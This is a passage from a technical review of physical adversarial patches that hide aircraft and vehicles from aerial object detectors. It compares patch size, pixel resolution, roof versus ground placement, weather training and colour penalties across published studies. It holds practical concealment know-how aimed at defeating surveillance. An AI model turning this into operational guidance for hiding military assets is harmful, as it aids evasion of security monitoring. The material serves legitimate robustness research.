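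Even a patch covering 8% of the box seems too small to explain a loss of 47.7 points by itself, so other causes probably contributed. An aircraft fills only part of its box, since there is empty ground between the wings and the tail. If it fills a third, a patch on 8% of the box can cover up to 24% of the aircraft, including the place where the wings meet the fuselage. The choice of ground truth also affects the result. An aircraft that scored 0.42 in the clean image counts as much as one that scored 0.95, but a slight disturbance is enough to push the first below the threshold. A real aircraft that scored 0.38 in the clean image is missing from the ground truth, so it counts as a false alarm if the detector reports it later. Adhikari and colleagues don't break down the results by aircraft size or clean score, so it is unknown how much each cause contributed.

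### One patch or several

Adhikari and colleagues tried two patches because a crew might find two small sheets easier to fit on an uneven surface than one larger one. They kept the total area nearly constant, at 1.1% of the box for the pair and 1% for the single patch. The pair still did no better in this test.

One possible reason is that each part of a divided patch has less room for a pattern. On the fighter at 30 centimetres per pixel, the single small patch is five pixels wide, enough for a centre and two rings, while each patch in the pair is about four pixels wide. The experiment does not show the effect of adding a second patch of the same size, which would double the total patch area.

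In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) argues that attacks on detectors have grown stronger over the years mainly because their patches have grown larger. In the supporting tests with printed shirts, a single 35 by 25 centimetre patch on the chest hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 43% of video frames, while a shirt covered with a repeated pattern of eight-centimetre squares did so in 89%. The second shirt had more copies, more area and a differently computed pattern, so it is unclear which of these helped. Covering the whole surface of an aircraft would also give up the patch's advantage over a net.

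Some researchers have spread a patch out as a thin grid or star. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, explain that a spread-out shape reaches more of the features that the network uses while changing fewer pixels. However, existing methods compute a new shape for every image, and a printed patch cannot be replaced for each photograph that a drone takes. Lu and colleagues therefore used a rectangle. They based their comparison of the two approaches on earlier work and did not test it on aircraft.

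### Whether a patch works at a size other than its own

Adhikari and colleagues also shrank the large patch to the size of the small one and tested it on the same images. The shrunken patch lowered the AP by 23.6 points compared with the control, while the same patch at its original size lowered it by 47 points. They conclude that a patch still works in a configuration it was not computed for, but less well.

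This comparison changes two things at once, because the shrunken patch is out of its proper scale and also covers only a quarter of the area. A better comparison is with the patch that the team computed at the small size, which covers the same area as the shrunken one and gained 56.2 points over the control. The shrunken patch achieved only 42% of that gain, and since the two areas are equal, the shortfall comes from the pattern.

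Niederhut obtained the opposite result with the shirts. Niederhut computed one pattern to fill 30% of the box around a person and another to fill 20%, and put each on two shirts, at 35 by 25 centimetres and at 25 by 19. The 30% pattern hid the wearer in 43% of frames at the larger size and 22% at the smaller. The 20% pattern hid the wearer in 0% of frames at the larger size and 2% at the smaller, hardly better than a checkerboard shirt, which never hid the wearer. Roughly halving the area halved the success of the first pattern but barely affected the second, so these results do not support the idea that only area matters. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard for the optimisation to find when the patch is very small.

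The aircraft result deserves more weight here because the test used 850 different images. Each shirt appeared in a single clip of about six seconds, with one wearer two metres from the camera, so its 200 or so frames are nearly identical. However, both studies computed only one pattern per size, so a weak pattern in either could be due to an unlucky run of the optimisation.

### From metres to pixels

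A printed sheet's width in the photograph, in pixels, is its real width divided by the ground sampling distance. Woo and Lee printed their car-roof patch at A0 size (1,189 by 841 millimetres) from a digital pattern of 200 by 160 pixels.

| Ground sampling distance | Size of the sheet in the photograph | Pixels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 24 × 17 pixels | about 400 |
| 15 cm | 8 × 6 pixels | about 44 |
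| 30 cm | 4 × 3 pixels | about 11 |

The digital pattern has 32,000 pixels. At a ground sampling distance of 5 centimetres, each pixel of the photograph averages about 80 pattern pixels, and at 30 centimetres almost 2,900. Doubling the camera's height with the same lens doubles the ground sampling distance, so the patch covers a quarter as many pixels in the photograph.

The vehicle tests by Sun and colleagues allow this effect to be roughly separated from the effect of area. They used a consumer drone to photograph vehicles from straight above at heights of 50, 70 and 90 metres. They then computed one pattern against YOLOv8 and pasted it onto every roof in the images, at 50 by 50 pixels for the 50-metre images, 40 by 40 for 70 metres and 30 by 30 for 90 metres. Two further rounds used smaller copies of the same pattern. The table lists all the results by height and patch width in pixels.

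| Patch width | AP at 50 m | AP at 70 m | AP at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| 50 pixels | 33.7% | – | – |
| 40 pixels | 34.7% | 10.0% | – |
| 30 pixels | 84.2% | 39.9% | 74.5% |
| 20 pixels | – | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| 10 pixels | – | – | 98.4% |

The share of the vehicle that the patch covers affects how well the patch works. A patch 40 pixels wide worked better from 70 metres than from 50 because the vehicle was smaller in the image, so the patch covered a larger share of it.

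However, the share of a vehicle that a patch covers does not fully explain its effect. If the drone's lens stayed the same, a patch 20 pixels wide at 90 metres covers the same share of a vehicle as one 36 pixels wide at 50 metres. At 50 metres the detector scored 84.2% against a 30-pixel patch and 34.7% against a 40-pixel patch, so a 36-pixel patch should have had a considerable effect. The 20-pixel patch at 90 metres had no effect, probably because 20 pixels were too few to reproduce the patch's pattern.

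Height also weakened the patches that Sun and colleagues computed against two other detectors. Faster R-CNN scored 17.5% at 50 metres, 29.0% at 70 and 51.1% at 90 against a patch made for it. DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 50.7%, 73.9% and 87.5% against its own. At the same lens setting, the patches for 70 and 90 metres represent slightly larger sheets than the one for 50 metres, so the patches covering less of the vehicle cannot explain why they weakened. The YOLOv8 patch, however, worked best at 70 metres. A single pattern was used for all three heights, and the optimisation may have favoured one of them.

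At first sight, Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a patch can be too large. They tested five sizes of patch for hiding aircraft in DOTA images from a YOLOv3 detector. Without a patch, the detector's average precision (AP) was 93.1%.

| Size of the digital pattern | AP with the patch |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 pixels | 62.3% |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 54.8% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 44.9% |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 47.7% |
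| 50 × 50 pixels | 49.0% |

But their software rescaled each pattern to fit the aircraft, using a factor inversely proportional to the pattern's width, so all five patches covered the same area. The experiment therefore varied how much detail the pattern could hold. Increasing the pattern's width from 10 to 30 pixels strengthened the attack, and increasing it further weakened the attack slightly. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger patterns contained noise-like pixels left over from the optimisation. Another likely factor is that an aircraft image with room for only 15 or 20 pixels of patch cannot show the detail of a pattern 50 pixels wide. The experiment had no control patch of random colours, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 93.1% came from simply covering part of the aircraft.

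Niederhut's all-over patterned shirt shows that a fine pattern can fail at low resolution even when it covers a large area. The shirt hid its wearer in 89% of full-size video frames, 79% of frames reduced to half the width and height, and 7% of frames reduced to a quarter of the width and height. It covered the same share of the person throughout, and only the number of pixels changed.

The most demanding test of scale took place in a Californian desert and is reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The team used Lee and Kolter's method against Faster R-CNN. This method raises the detector's total error, and in practice its patches mostly cause false detections at the patch itself and sometimes suppress real ones nearby. In digital tests, larger patches did more damage. On the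 COWC aerial images of cars, the mAP fell from 0.45 to 0.19 with a patch 160 pixels wide and to zero with one 320 pixels wide. Untrained patches of random colours in the same two sizes lowered it to 0.40 and 0.27. The team did not hold the covered area constant, and the result for the larger random patch shows how much of the damage came from covering the scene.

A patch could lower mAP without hiding the object. In low-flying drone images of a military vehicle, the larger patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found the vehicle but also produced many false alarms. Such a patch would fail to hide an aircraft, because the false alarms would lead an operator to the right place.

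Hartnett and colleagues then printed patches on sheets of up to four by four feet (1.2 metres square), fixed them to the roof of a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch hid the Jeep or produced the expected false detections. Close-up phone pictures of the same sheets did produce false detections, so the prints were at least partly usable. Digital copies pasted into the desert images also worked.

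The team suspects that scale was the main problem, and their figures support this. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30 centimetres per pixel, so it would cover 48 by 48 metres on the ground. The printed sheet was about 40 times smaller in each direction. In a further digital test, shrinking the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel the effect.

Some patches are less fragile. The large aircraft patch of Adhikari and colleagues kept about half its effect when its width was halved. They had resized it during optimisation to fit aircraft of many sizes, whereas Hartnett and colleagues optimised nearly all their patches at a single size. For one patch, Hartnett and colleagues added random resizing, between half and double the original size, and saw no improvement. Their result is strong evidence that a patch with good digital scores can fail from the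 air, but weaker evidence against patches that suppress objectness, because they did not test any.

Van Lier and colleagues studied an attack that adds a faint pattern to the entire image file instead of placing a patch in the scene, so the pattern keeps its full resolution however small the vehicle appears. They computed the pattern from video of vehicles 1,500 metres away and applied it at the other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres, where it typically lowered the mAP by more than 95%. This fits the view that printed patches weaken with distance because they lose pixels, though the pattern also altered every pixel of the vehicle, which a small printed patch cannot do.

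One proposal for printed patches is a self-similar pattern, which repeats its structure at several scales so that some of it remains visible when distance blurs the rest. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* is based on this idea. Experiments with scale models, such as the proportionally scaled ones in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), can test such patterns cheaply. They keep the patch the same size relative to the target, but they imitate a real flight only if the camera records the model with as few pixels as a drone would record the aircraft.

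How many pixels a patch needs is still unclear. In the YOLOv8 test, the minimum width was between 20 and 30 pixels. To be 30 pixels wide, an A0 sheet needs a photograph with a resolution of 4 centimetres per pixel or better, a 1.5-metre patch on a fighter needs 5 centimetres, and a seven-metre patch on an airliner needs 23. But if the DOTA images had about 30 centimetres per pixel, the small aircraft patch worked with only 5 to 12 pixels. It may have needed fewer because it was optimised for that size from the start, while the 20-pixel patch on the vehicles was a shrunken copy of a larger one. No experiment has yet varied the number of pixels while keeping constant the share of the object covered and how well the pattern is fitted to its size.

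## Patch position: printed patterns on a vehicle and on the ground around it

A pattern on the ground would be easier to use than one on an aircraft, because a crew could lay it out before the aircraft arrived and would not have to fit a flat sheet to a curved fuselage. *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (2022) proposed putting target objects on a computed background partly because patches pasted onto each object suit complex shapes badly. Du and colleagues make a similar point about cars, which can drive into a pattern already on the ground. However, the whole object stays in view, so the pattern can only work through the detector's use of context.

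### How a pattern that does not touch an object can lower its score

Saha and colleagues showed that a patch in the corner of a photograph can suppress detections elsewhere in it. The last step in YOLOv3's calculation of objectness helps to explain how. The network adds up weighted features to get a number z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1:

objectness = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The features draw on a large area of the image, so the sum reflects both the object and the ground beside it. To reduce the score from 0.9 to 0.3, a pattern has to lower the sum z by about 3, from 2.2 to −0.8, and the change can come from any part of the image. Suppose a car contributes 1.7 and the asphalt around it 0.5. If printed strips make the ground contribute −2.5 instead, the sum falls to −0.8 and the score to 0.31, although the car still contributes 1.7. A real network mixes the two earlier in the calculation,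 so their contributions can't be separated this neatly.

In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for this use of context in aerial detectors with Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image whose features most increase a chosen score. The maps highlighted both the aircraft and the ground around them. This agrees with the experiments of Saha and colleagues, though a map is weaker evidence than the changes Saha and colleagues made to the network.

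A patch should work less well the farther it is from the object it hides. In a 2020 experiment by Adhikari and colleagues, a large patch beside the aircraft outperformed its control by only a third as much as one on top of the aircraft did. Du and colleagues gave ground patterns a better chance of working by placing them on three sides of the object.

### A roof sheet against ground strips in simulation

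Du and colleagues tested two designs against their YOLOv3 car detector. One was an A0 sheet for the roof, and the other was three narrow strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid around the car in the shape of the Greek letter Π. The strips cover 1.92 square metres in total, nearly twice the area of the roof sheet, so the two designs differ in area as well as position.

The team photographed a side street from a tenth floor, about 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres. They tried the strips only in the street, because cars in the car park stood so close together that strips around one would have covered its neighbours.

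They scored the simulated attacks by the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), which in slightly simplified notation is

AORR = (1/n) Σ (s − s′) / s

where n is the number of cars, s is a car's objectness without the patch and s′ its objectness with it. Only cars that scored at least 0.5 in the clean image count. In the patched image, the software lowers the threshold almost to zero and takes the highest-scoring box that still overlaps the car sufficiently, so even a well-hidden car has a score to compare.

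| Scene and pattern | Random control | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof sheet | 0.290 | 0.712 |
| Side street, ground strips | 0.220 | 0.814 |
| Car park, roof sheet | 0.513 | 0.878 |

In the street, the strips lowered objectness by 81% on average and the roof sheet by 71%. The strips also outperformed their control by more, 59 percentage points compared with 42 for the roof sheet. In the car park, a sheet of random colours halved the average score. Du and colleagues do not explain why it had a much larger effect there than in the street, but the difference shows that a control result from one scene cannot be applied to another.

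### The same patterns on paper

The team then printed the optimised patterns on coated paper and filmed three of their own cars (grey, white and blue). The street videos have 4,699 frames with a pattern (about three minutes at 25 frames per second) and 526 without (about 21 seconds). The car park videos have 1,084 frames with a pattern and 1,042 without.

The position of the car, the camera and the light all change between recordings, so no frame with a patch has an exact counterpart without one. Du and colleagues therefore compared averages, using the objectness score ratio (OSR):

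OSR = mean score with the printed patch / mean score without it

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. The last column of the table applies each ratio to an imaginary car that scores 0.9 without a patch.

| Scene | Car | Pattern | Conditions | OSR | Score of a car that had 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Roof sheet | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 | 0.31 |
| Street | Grey | Roof sheet | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.23 |
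| Street | Grey | Roof sheet | Parked, shade | 0.255 | 0.23 |
| Street | Grey | Ground strips | Parked, sun | 0.429 | 0.39 |
| Street | White | Roof sheet | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 | 0.26 |
| Street | White | Roof sheet | Parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.26 |
| Street | White | Roof sheet | Parked, shade | 0.197 | 0.18 |
| Street | White | Ground strips | Parked, sun | 0.748 | 0.67 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof sheet | Parked, sun | 0.509 | 0.46 |
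| Car park | Blue | Roof sheet | Parked, shade | 0.208 | 0.19 |
| Car park | White | Roof sheet | Parked, sun | 0.746 | 0.67 |

With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 goes undetected only if the ratio is below about 0.56. The strips around the white car gave a ratio of 0.67, so the detector would still have found it. It would also have found the white car in the car park, which had a sheet on its roof.

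The ranking of the two designs reversed once they were printed. The fairest comparison is between parked cars in the sun, where the roof sheet did clearly better than the strips on both cars. Its ratio was 0.251 on the grey car and 0.285 on the white car, compared with 0.429 and 0.748 for the strips. These results come from only two cars in one street, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the thousands of frames provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

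Simulation predicted the result for the roof sheet in the street fairly well. An AORR of 0.712 means that about 29% of the score remained, and the printed sheets left 20% to 34%. For the strips, the simulation left about 19% and the print left 43% and 75%. Simulation failed to predict the roof sheet's results in the car park, where the sheet did better than in the street when simulated (12% remained) but worse when printed (21%, 51% and 75%). The two measures are not exactly equivalent, because AORR averages each car's relative loss and OSR divides one average by another.

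The reason is unclear from the car park results. The drone flew higher than the balcony used in the street, and the team computed a separate pattern for each scene. The blue car stood in the shade and the other two in the sun, so colour and light changed together. In the street, light made little difference to the grey car and a moderate difference to the white car, so sunshine alone is an unlikely explanation. The blue car also scored lower than the others without a patch, but Du and colleagues judge the attack on it more successful even after allowing for this.

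The field test had no printed control, so the ratios include any effect that a sheet of paper in the same place would have had regardless of its pattern. The simulated controls give a rough idea of how large that effect might be. In simulation, random colours on the roof left about 49% of the score in the car park, and random strips left about 78% in the street. The printed roof sheets on the grey and white cars in the car park left 51% and 75%, no better than the random colours. The printed strips around the white car left 75%, hardly better than the random strips. The roof sheets in the street did much better than their simulated control, which left 71%, so the computed pattern probably mattered there.

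An average also doesn't show how often the detector finds a car. Suppose a car scores 0.9 without a patch and the average ratio is 0.5. The car might score 0.45 in every frame, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would never find it. Or it might score 0.9 in half the frames and 0 in the rest, and the detector would find it in half the frames. For video, Du and colleagues therefore also defined a normalised detection rate (NDR), the share of frames in which the car scores above the threshold with the patch, divided by the same share without it. They plotted this rate at different thresholds for the roof sheets but not for the strips.

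A single picture can also overstate how well a patch works. In the paper's example of a car surrounded by strips, the score falls from 0.914 to 0.288, a ratio of 0.32. That is a larger proportional drop than the average for either car.

### Why simulation favoured the strips

Woo and Lee repeated the simulated comparison in 2026 with the same detector type, side street and two designs. They added a third design with only two strips, one on each side of the car. Their table of results for printed patches reproduces the measurements of Du and colleagues, whom the caption credits. The ratios are identical, and the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames are the sums of the earlier frame counts. Only one field test therefore supports the printed roof sheet's advantage, and nobody has printed the two-strip design.

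The table shows the simulated results on images without added weather. Without any patch, the detector's mAP was 56.22%.

| Placement | Area in print | AORR, control | AORR, optimised | mAP, control | mAP, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet | 1.00 m² | 29.06% | 72.59% | 20.01% | 5.98% |
| Three strips | 1.92 m² | 20.65% | 85.51% | 27.28% | 7.46% |
| Two side strips | 1.28 m² | 15.66% | 67.43% | 39.65% | 10.85% |

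The AORR values agree well with those of Du and colleagues, and the three strips again rank first. By mAP, however, the roof sheet is slightly stronger than the strips, even in simulation. In the supplement to the paper by Du and colleagues, the strips are ahead by average precision.

A control sheet of random colours on the roof lowered the mAP by 36 points, from 56.22% to 20.01%, and the optimised pattern lowered it by only another 14. Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns mainly caused the drop in performance. That fits the AORR, which rises from 29% to 73%, but not the mAP, where the random sheet accounts for almost three quarters of the loss. An A0 sheet covers roughly an eighth of a medium-sized car seen from above and hides most of the roof, so it is not surprising that it disturbs a car detector. It may also shift the detector's box so that it no longer overlaps the car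 enough to count as correct. This counts as a missed car in the mAP, but the AORR may reflect only a small fall in the score.

It is odder that strips of random colours around the car cause a 29-point drop, as they are not supposed to cover it. The software may be partly responsible, because it randomly rotated each pattern by up to 20 degrees about the centre of the car's box. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide and a 3.2-metre strip runs alongside it, 1.1 metres from its centre line. Turning the strip by 20 degrees brings one end within half a metre of the centre line, on top of the car, where no real strip on the ground could be. Neither study tested this explanation, but if such overlaps were common in the simulation, they would exaggerate the strips' effect there and help to explain why the strips did so much worse in print.

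Woo and Lee offer a different explanation. In simulation, the strips always have the right size and position relative to the car. On a real street, a changed viewpoint, an obstacle or a small error in laying them out alters that relationship, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car and stays visible. This is plausible, but the field test varied only the placement, so it did not test these possible causes.

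### Training with simulated weather

Woo and Lee describe software that accounts for weather when computing a patch for outdoor use. It pastes the patch into a photograph, then applies one of seven randomly chosen treatments to the whole picture, including the patch: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. It then shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and runs the detector.

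Both studies concluded that including weather when computing the patch did not help. In the street, Du and colleagues' roof sheet had an AORR of 0.602 when computed with weather and 0.712 when computed without it. The sheet computed without weather still had the higher AORR when they added weather to the test images, at 0.615 against 0.558. The order was the same in the car park and, according to the supplement, for average precision.

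Woo and Lee's AORR values also favour training without weather, for all three placements, but their mAP values point the other way.

| Placement | AORR, trained without weather | AORR, trained with weather | mAP, trained without weather | mAP, trained with weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet | 72.59% | 53.76% | 5.98% | 4.10% |
| Three strips | 85.51% | 79.37% | 7.46% | 4.93% |
| Two side strips | 67.43% | 66.46% | 10.85% | 5.54% |

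A lower mAP means a stronger attack, so by this measure the weather-trained patterns did better in every row. They also had the lower mAP in all three cases when the test images included weather. Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent, which is true when comparing patched images with clean ones but not when comparing training methods.

The two measures can disagree because AORR keeps rising as a car's score falls further below the threshold, even though the car is already hidden. Suppose ten cars each score 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. A pattern that lowers every score to 0.45 hides all ten cars, with an average reduction of 50%. A pattern that lowers seven scores to 0.05 and leaves three at 0.9 hides only seven cars, but its average reduction is 66%. Weather training might similarly produce a pattern that works moderately well on almost every car, but only the individual scores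 could confirm this, and Woo and Lee report averages.

The differences may also be partly chance. Neither study reports how much the results vary when researchers compute the same patch several times, but comparing the two studies gives an indication. For the weather-trained roof sheet on clean images, Du and colleagues measured 60.2% and Woo and Lee 53.8%. For random strips on images with weather, they measured 29.1% and 10.7% respectively. Several of the gaps between the training methods are smaller than these differences between the studies.

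Woo and Lee suggest that weather makes the gradients less consistent from one step to the next and partly masks the patch. Their settings could make both problems worse. Darkening multiplies an image's lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1, so some training images are nearly black. The detector would find few cars in these with or without a patch, so they would contribute little to the optimisation.

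Simulated weather alone lowered the detector's mAP from 56.22% to 34.15%, so bad weather makes a car much harder to detect even without a patch. It is unknown whether weather training helps a printed patch, because Du and colleagues printed only patterns computed without it and filmed them in sun and shade, not in rain, fog or snow.

### Backgrounds as large as the aircraft

If a pattern on the ground works through context, a larger pattern should work better. In *CBA*, a longer version of their study of context, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore covered all the ground immediately around an aircraft. They photographed a model aircraft on a black surface, extracted its outline with software, and optimised only the pixels outside the outline. The printed sheet has an aircraft-shaped gap in its pattern, where the real object stands.

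Fitting this background around the aircraft in existing photographs was hard, because the outlines differed and the pattern covered parts of wings and tails. The team instead pasted the sheet, with the model's picture in it, next to each aircraft. They then minimised the mean objectness of all the aircraft the detector found, on the sheet and beside it. The loss also included the usual smoothness penalty.

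For the physical test, the researchers photographed 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on printed backgrounds. They trained 20 detectors on DOTA and computed a background for each. The table gives the average confidence for some of these detectors, with any aircraft below 0.2 counted as zero. The middle column gives the results for patches placed on the aircraft, computed with the earlier method of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*.

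| Detector | No patch | Patch on the aircraft | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.014 |
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.022 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.438 |

Of the 16 detectors for which Lian and colleagues give detailed results, ten found none of the 18 aircraft on the backgrounds. This is more impressive because the threshold was low, whereas most patch studies count an object as hidden once its score falls below 0.4 or 0.5. Patterns placed only beside the aircraft seem to be much weaker, since patches of the earlier method in that position left Faster R-CNN's average confidence at 0.968.

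The background pattern also covered a far larger area than the patches on the aircraft. To separate the effect of size from that of method, the team enlarged the earlier method's patterns and put them in the same position as their own. The enlarged patterns barely changed the detections, which suggests that size alone does not explain the result. The team showed this comparison in pictures, without averages, and did not report a control with a background of random colours.

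The team also ran a digital test in which they pasted the sheets beside the aircraft, as in training, so the aircraft being scored stood on ordinary ground. The background designed for YOLOv2 left an AP of 62.6%, while a patch on the aircraft left 6.3%. When each background was tested on the detector it was made for, it was the strongest attack for only one of the ten detectors. The digital test therefore provides little evidence about an aircraft standing on the pattern, and the strong results come entirely from the scale models.

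At full size, the method would need a lot of material. A background that just filled the bounding box of a 15-metre fighter would cover 225 square metres, and one for a 35-metre airliner would cover 1,225. If the fighter covered a third of its background, about 150 square metres of print would remain visible. A painted parking stand might be more practical than a sheet, and aircraft could come and go without anyone handling the pattern. But the stand would hide an aircraft only while it was parked there, and the pattern would remain visible when the stand was empty.

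*Physical adversarial background patch against aerial object detection based on Pareto efficiency* (Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this drawback with a method that, according to Woo and Lee, balances the strength of a background patch against its area. A design is Pareto-efficient if no other design is better in one respect without being worse in the other. In Woo and Lee's own results, judged by AORR, the two side strips are not efficient, because the roof sheet is both smaller (1.00 against 1.28 square metres) and stronger (73% against 67%). The three strips are efficient, because no smaller design matches their 86%. Judged by mAP, or by the results with printed patches, the roof sheet also beats the three strips and is the only efficient design. The designs such a method selects therefore depend on the measure used.

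Other teams have modified the background attack. In *Fooling Aerial Detectors by Background Attack via Dual-Adversarial-Induced Error Identification*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2024) observe that most such attacks make the detector treat the target as background. They propose one that aims to make the detector misidentify the target, which is less useful for hiding an aircraft. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) varies the background during training to suit complex surroundings. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) divides the sheet into two parts and optimises each against a different detector.

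### Searching for the best position

The studies described so far compared a few positions that people had chosen. A program could search for a better one, but trying every position would be slow. A 15-metre fighter is 50 pixels wide at 30 centimetres per pixel, and a patch five pixels wide can occupy 46 × 46 = 2,116 positions within the fighter's box. Each patch took 30 hours to compute in the 2020 experiment. At that rate, computing one for every position would take one graphics card about seven years.

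A method that needs less computation is to slide a plain grey square over the image and record how much the score falls at each position. This takes one run of the detector per position and shows which parts of the object the network depends on most. It may still miss the best place for a computed pattern, because such a pattern can do more than block the view. Another option is to optimise the position along with the colours. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (2025) proposes small patches that adapt to their location.

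A digital attack can move the patch for every image, but a printed sheet stays where the crew put it, so the search has to find one position that works on average across many photographs, heights and directions of flight. The crew must also be able to reach that position and fix a sheet there. A hatch or an antenna may rule out the centre of the fuselage, even if a patch there would be the most effective against the detector.

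The reversal that Du and colleagues found is a further reason for caution, because a program that ranked their two designs by simulated AORR would have chosen the ground strips, which did worse when printed and tested with both cars. Including small placement errors in the search would help, because a position that works only when the sheet is placed exactly would then score badly. The simulated errors would have to be realistic, and the simulation would also have to keep ground patterns off the car.

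### From the screen to the ground

Du and colleagues pasted their patterns into the training photographs at roughly the size the printed sheets would have there. The mismatch of scale in Hartnett and colleagues' desert test and the different objectives of the attacks probably explain part of the contrast between the two field tests.

Even at the correct size, a patch pasted into a photograph does not look like a printed one. Random changes to the pasted patch's brightness and contrast do not reproduce the colour of the light in the scene or the shadow of a nearby wall. Coated paper may also reflect sunlight into the camera, washing out the printed colours. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes*, argue that earlier work focused on random alterations and printable colours and neglected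 this difference in appearance.

Chen and colleagues use image harmonisation, which adjusts the colours and lighting of a pasted region to match the rest of the image. Including this step in the optimisation means the patch is tested against the detector looking more as it would in the scene, so the computed colours should be more likely to remain effective there. They also built a dataset of simulated three-dimensional scenes. However, harmonisation corrects appearance, so it would do little for the ground strips if Woo and Lee are right that small positioning errors weakened them.

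A renderer, a program that computes how a three-dimensional scene looks to a camera, can handle position and light together. *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing* uses one that simulates illumination, surface reflectance and atmospheric scattering, and trains the pattern at several distances. The gradient can pass back through the renderer, so the optimisation can account for all these effects. As the title indicates, the pattern covers the entire object. The same approach could in principle improve a small roof sheet, but success with full coverage would not show that a small patch is enough.

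Du and colleagues tested at 40 and 60 metres, with the lower camera on a balcony. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* covers a wider range, using photographs taken by a small consumer drone from 25 to 120 metres, and includes physical attacks on objects of different sizes. Its software scales the patch according to each photograph's recorded height, so the patch appears smaller in photographs taken from higher up. Hartnett and colleagues filmed their Jeep from about 120 metres. There appears to be no published flight test at such heights that compares a roof sheet with a pattern on the ground and includes a printed control for each.

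## Conspicuous patterns: when the patch gives the object away

A printed sheet that defeats a detector is still in the photograph, where a person or another program may notice it. Researchers call a patch's conspicuousness its saliency, but they use the term for different measurements. Colourfulness is computed from the patch's own pixels. Visibility to a person also depends on the patch's surroundings and how long the person looks. Whether a program detects the patch depends on the program's training examples. A black-and-white chequerboard on a grey runway has zero colourfulness, yet a person would notice it at once, and a program trained on colourful patches might miss it.

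### Colourfulness as a penalty

To penalise colourfulness in one of their patches, Adhikari and colleagues used a formula that other researchers had derived from people's ratings of images:

C = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3 · √(μ_rg² + μ_yb²)

with rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B

R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values, so rg gives the balance of red against green and yb the balance of yellow against blue. μ is the average over the patch, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the value varies from pixel to pixel.

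In a grey patch, R, G and B are equal in every pixel, so both balances are zero and so is C. In a patch that is half pure red and half pure green, on a scale from 0 to 255, the red pixels have an rg of 255 and the green pixels have an rg of −255, so rg has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 255. Every pixel has a yb of 127.5, so yb has a standard deviation of 0. C is therefore 255 + 0.3 × 127.5 = 293.25.

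A sheet of pure red scores only about 86 because its colour does not vary, though it would be glaring on a runway. Pure green also scores 86, whether it lies on concrete or grass. The formula does not include the surroundings or the contrast between light and dark, so a patch with a low score can still be easy to see.

The penalty itself may be partly responsible for this patch's weak effect, which Adhikari and colleagues attribute to its lack of colour. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common in such software, the red and green patch scores 1.15, while the objectness term cannot exceed 1. Adhikari and colleagues do not state the penalty's weight. If it was large, the optimisation may have weakened the attack considerably for a small reduction in colour.

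*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) later varied colour more carefully. It computed two-metre roof decals in a simulated city and changed only the set of colours that the optimisation could use. A decal succeeded if a model that had found the vehicle without it failed to find the vehicle with it. With eight colours of the average chroma (distance from grey) that the team's printer could reproduce, 32.8, the decal succeeded in 15.1% of cases. Colours of half that chroma lowered the rate to 10.3%. More vivid colours, with a chroma of 58.6, gave 14.2%, which is within the normal variation between runs of the 15.1% result.

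The choice of hues made a larger difference. Three palettes with the same number of colours and nearly the same chroma, but random hues, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. An attacker could therefore give up the most vivid colours without making the attack less successful, and printing removes many of them anyway. The colours in the chart that Shrestha and colleagues printed were 46% less chromatic than requested.

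These results come from a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and from only three test vehicles. A plain grey square of the same size made this model miss 8.2% of the vehicles, so the best palette added only about seven percentage points. On the four detectors in the study, the two main decals beat an unoptimised design by at most 2.6 points. Printed decals on model cars never succeeded, but the trial was too small to rule out the simulated rate.

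### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

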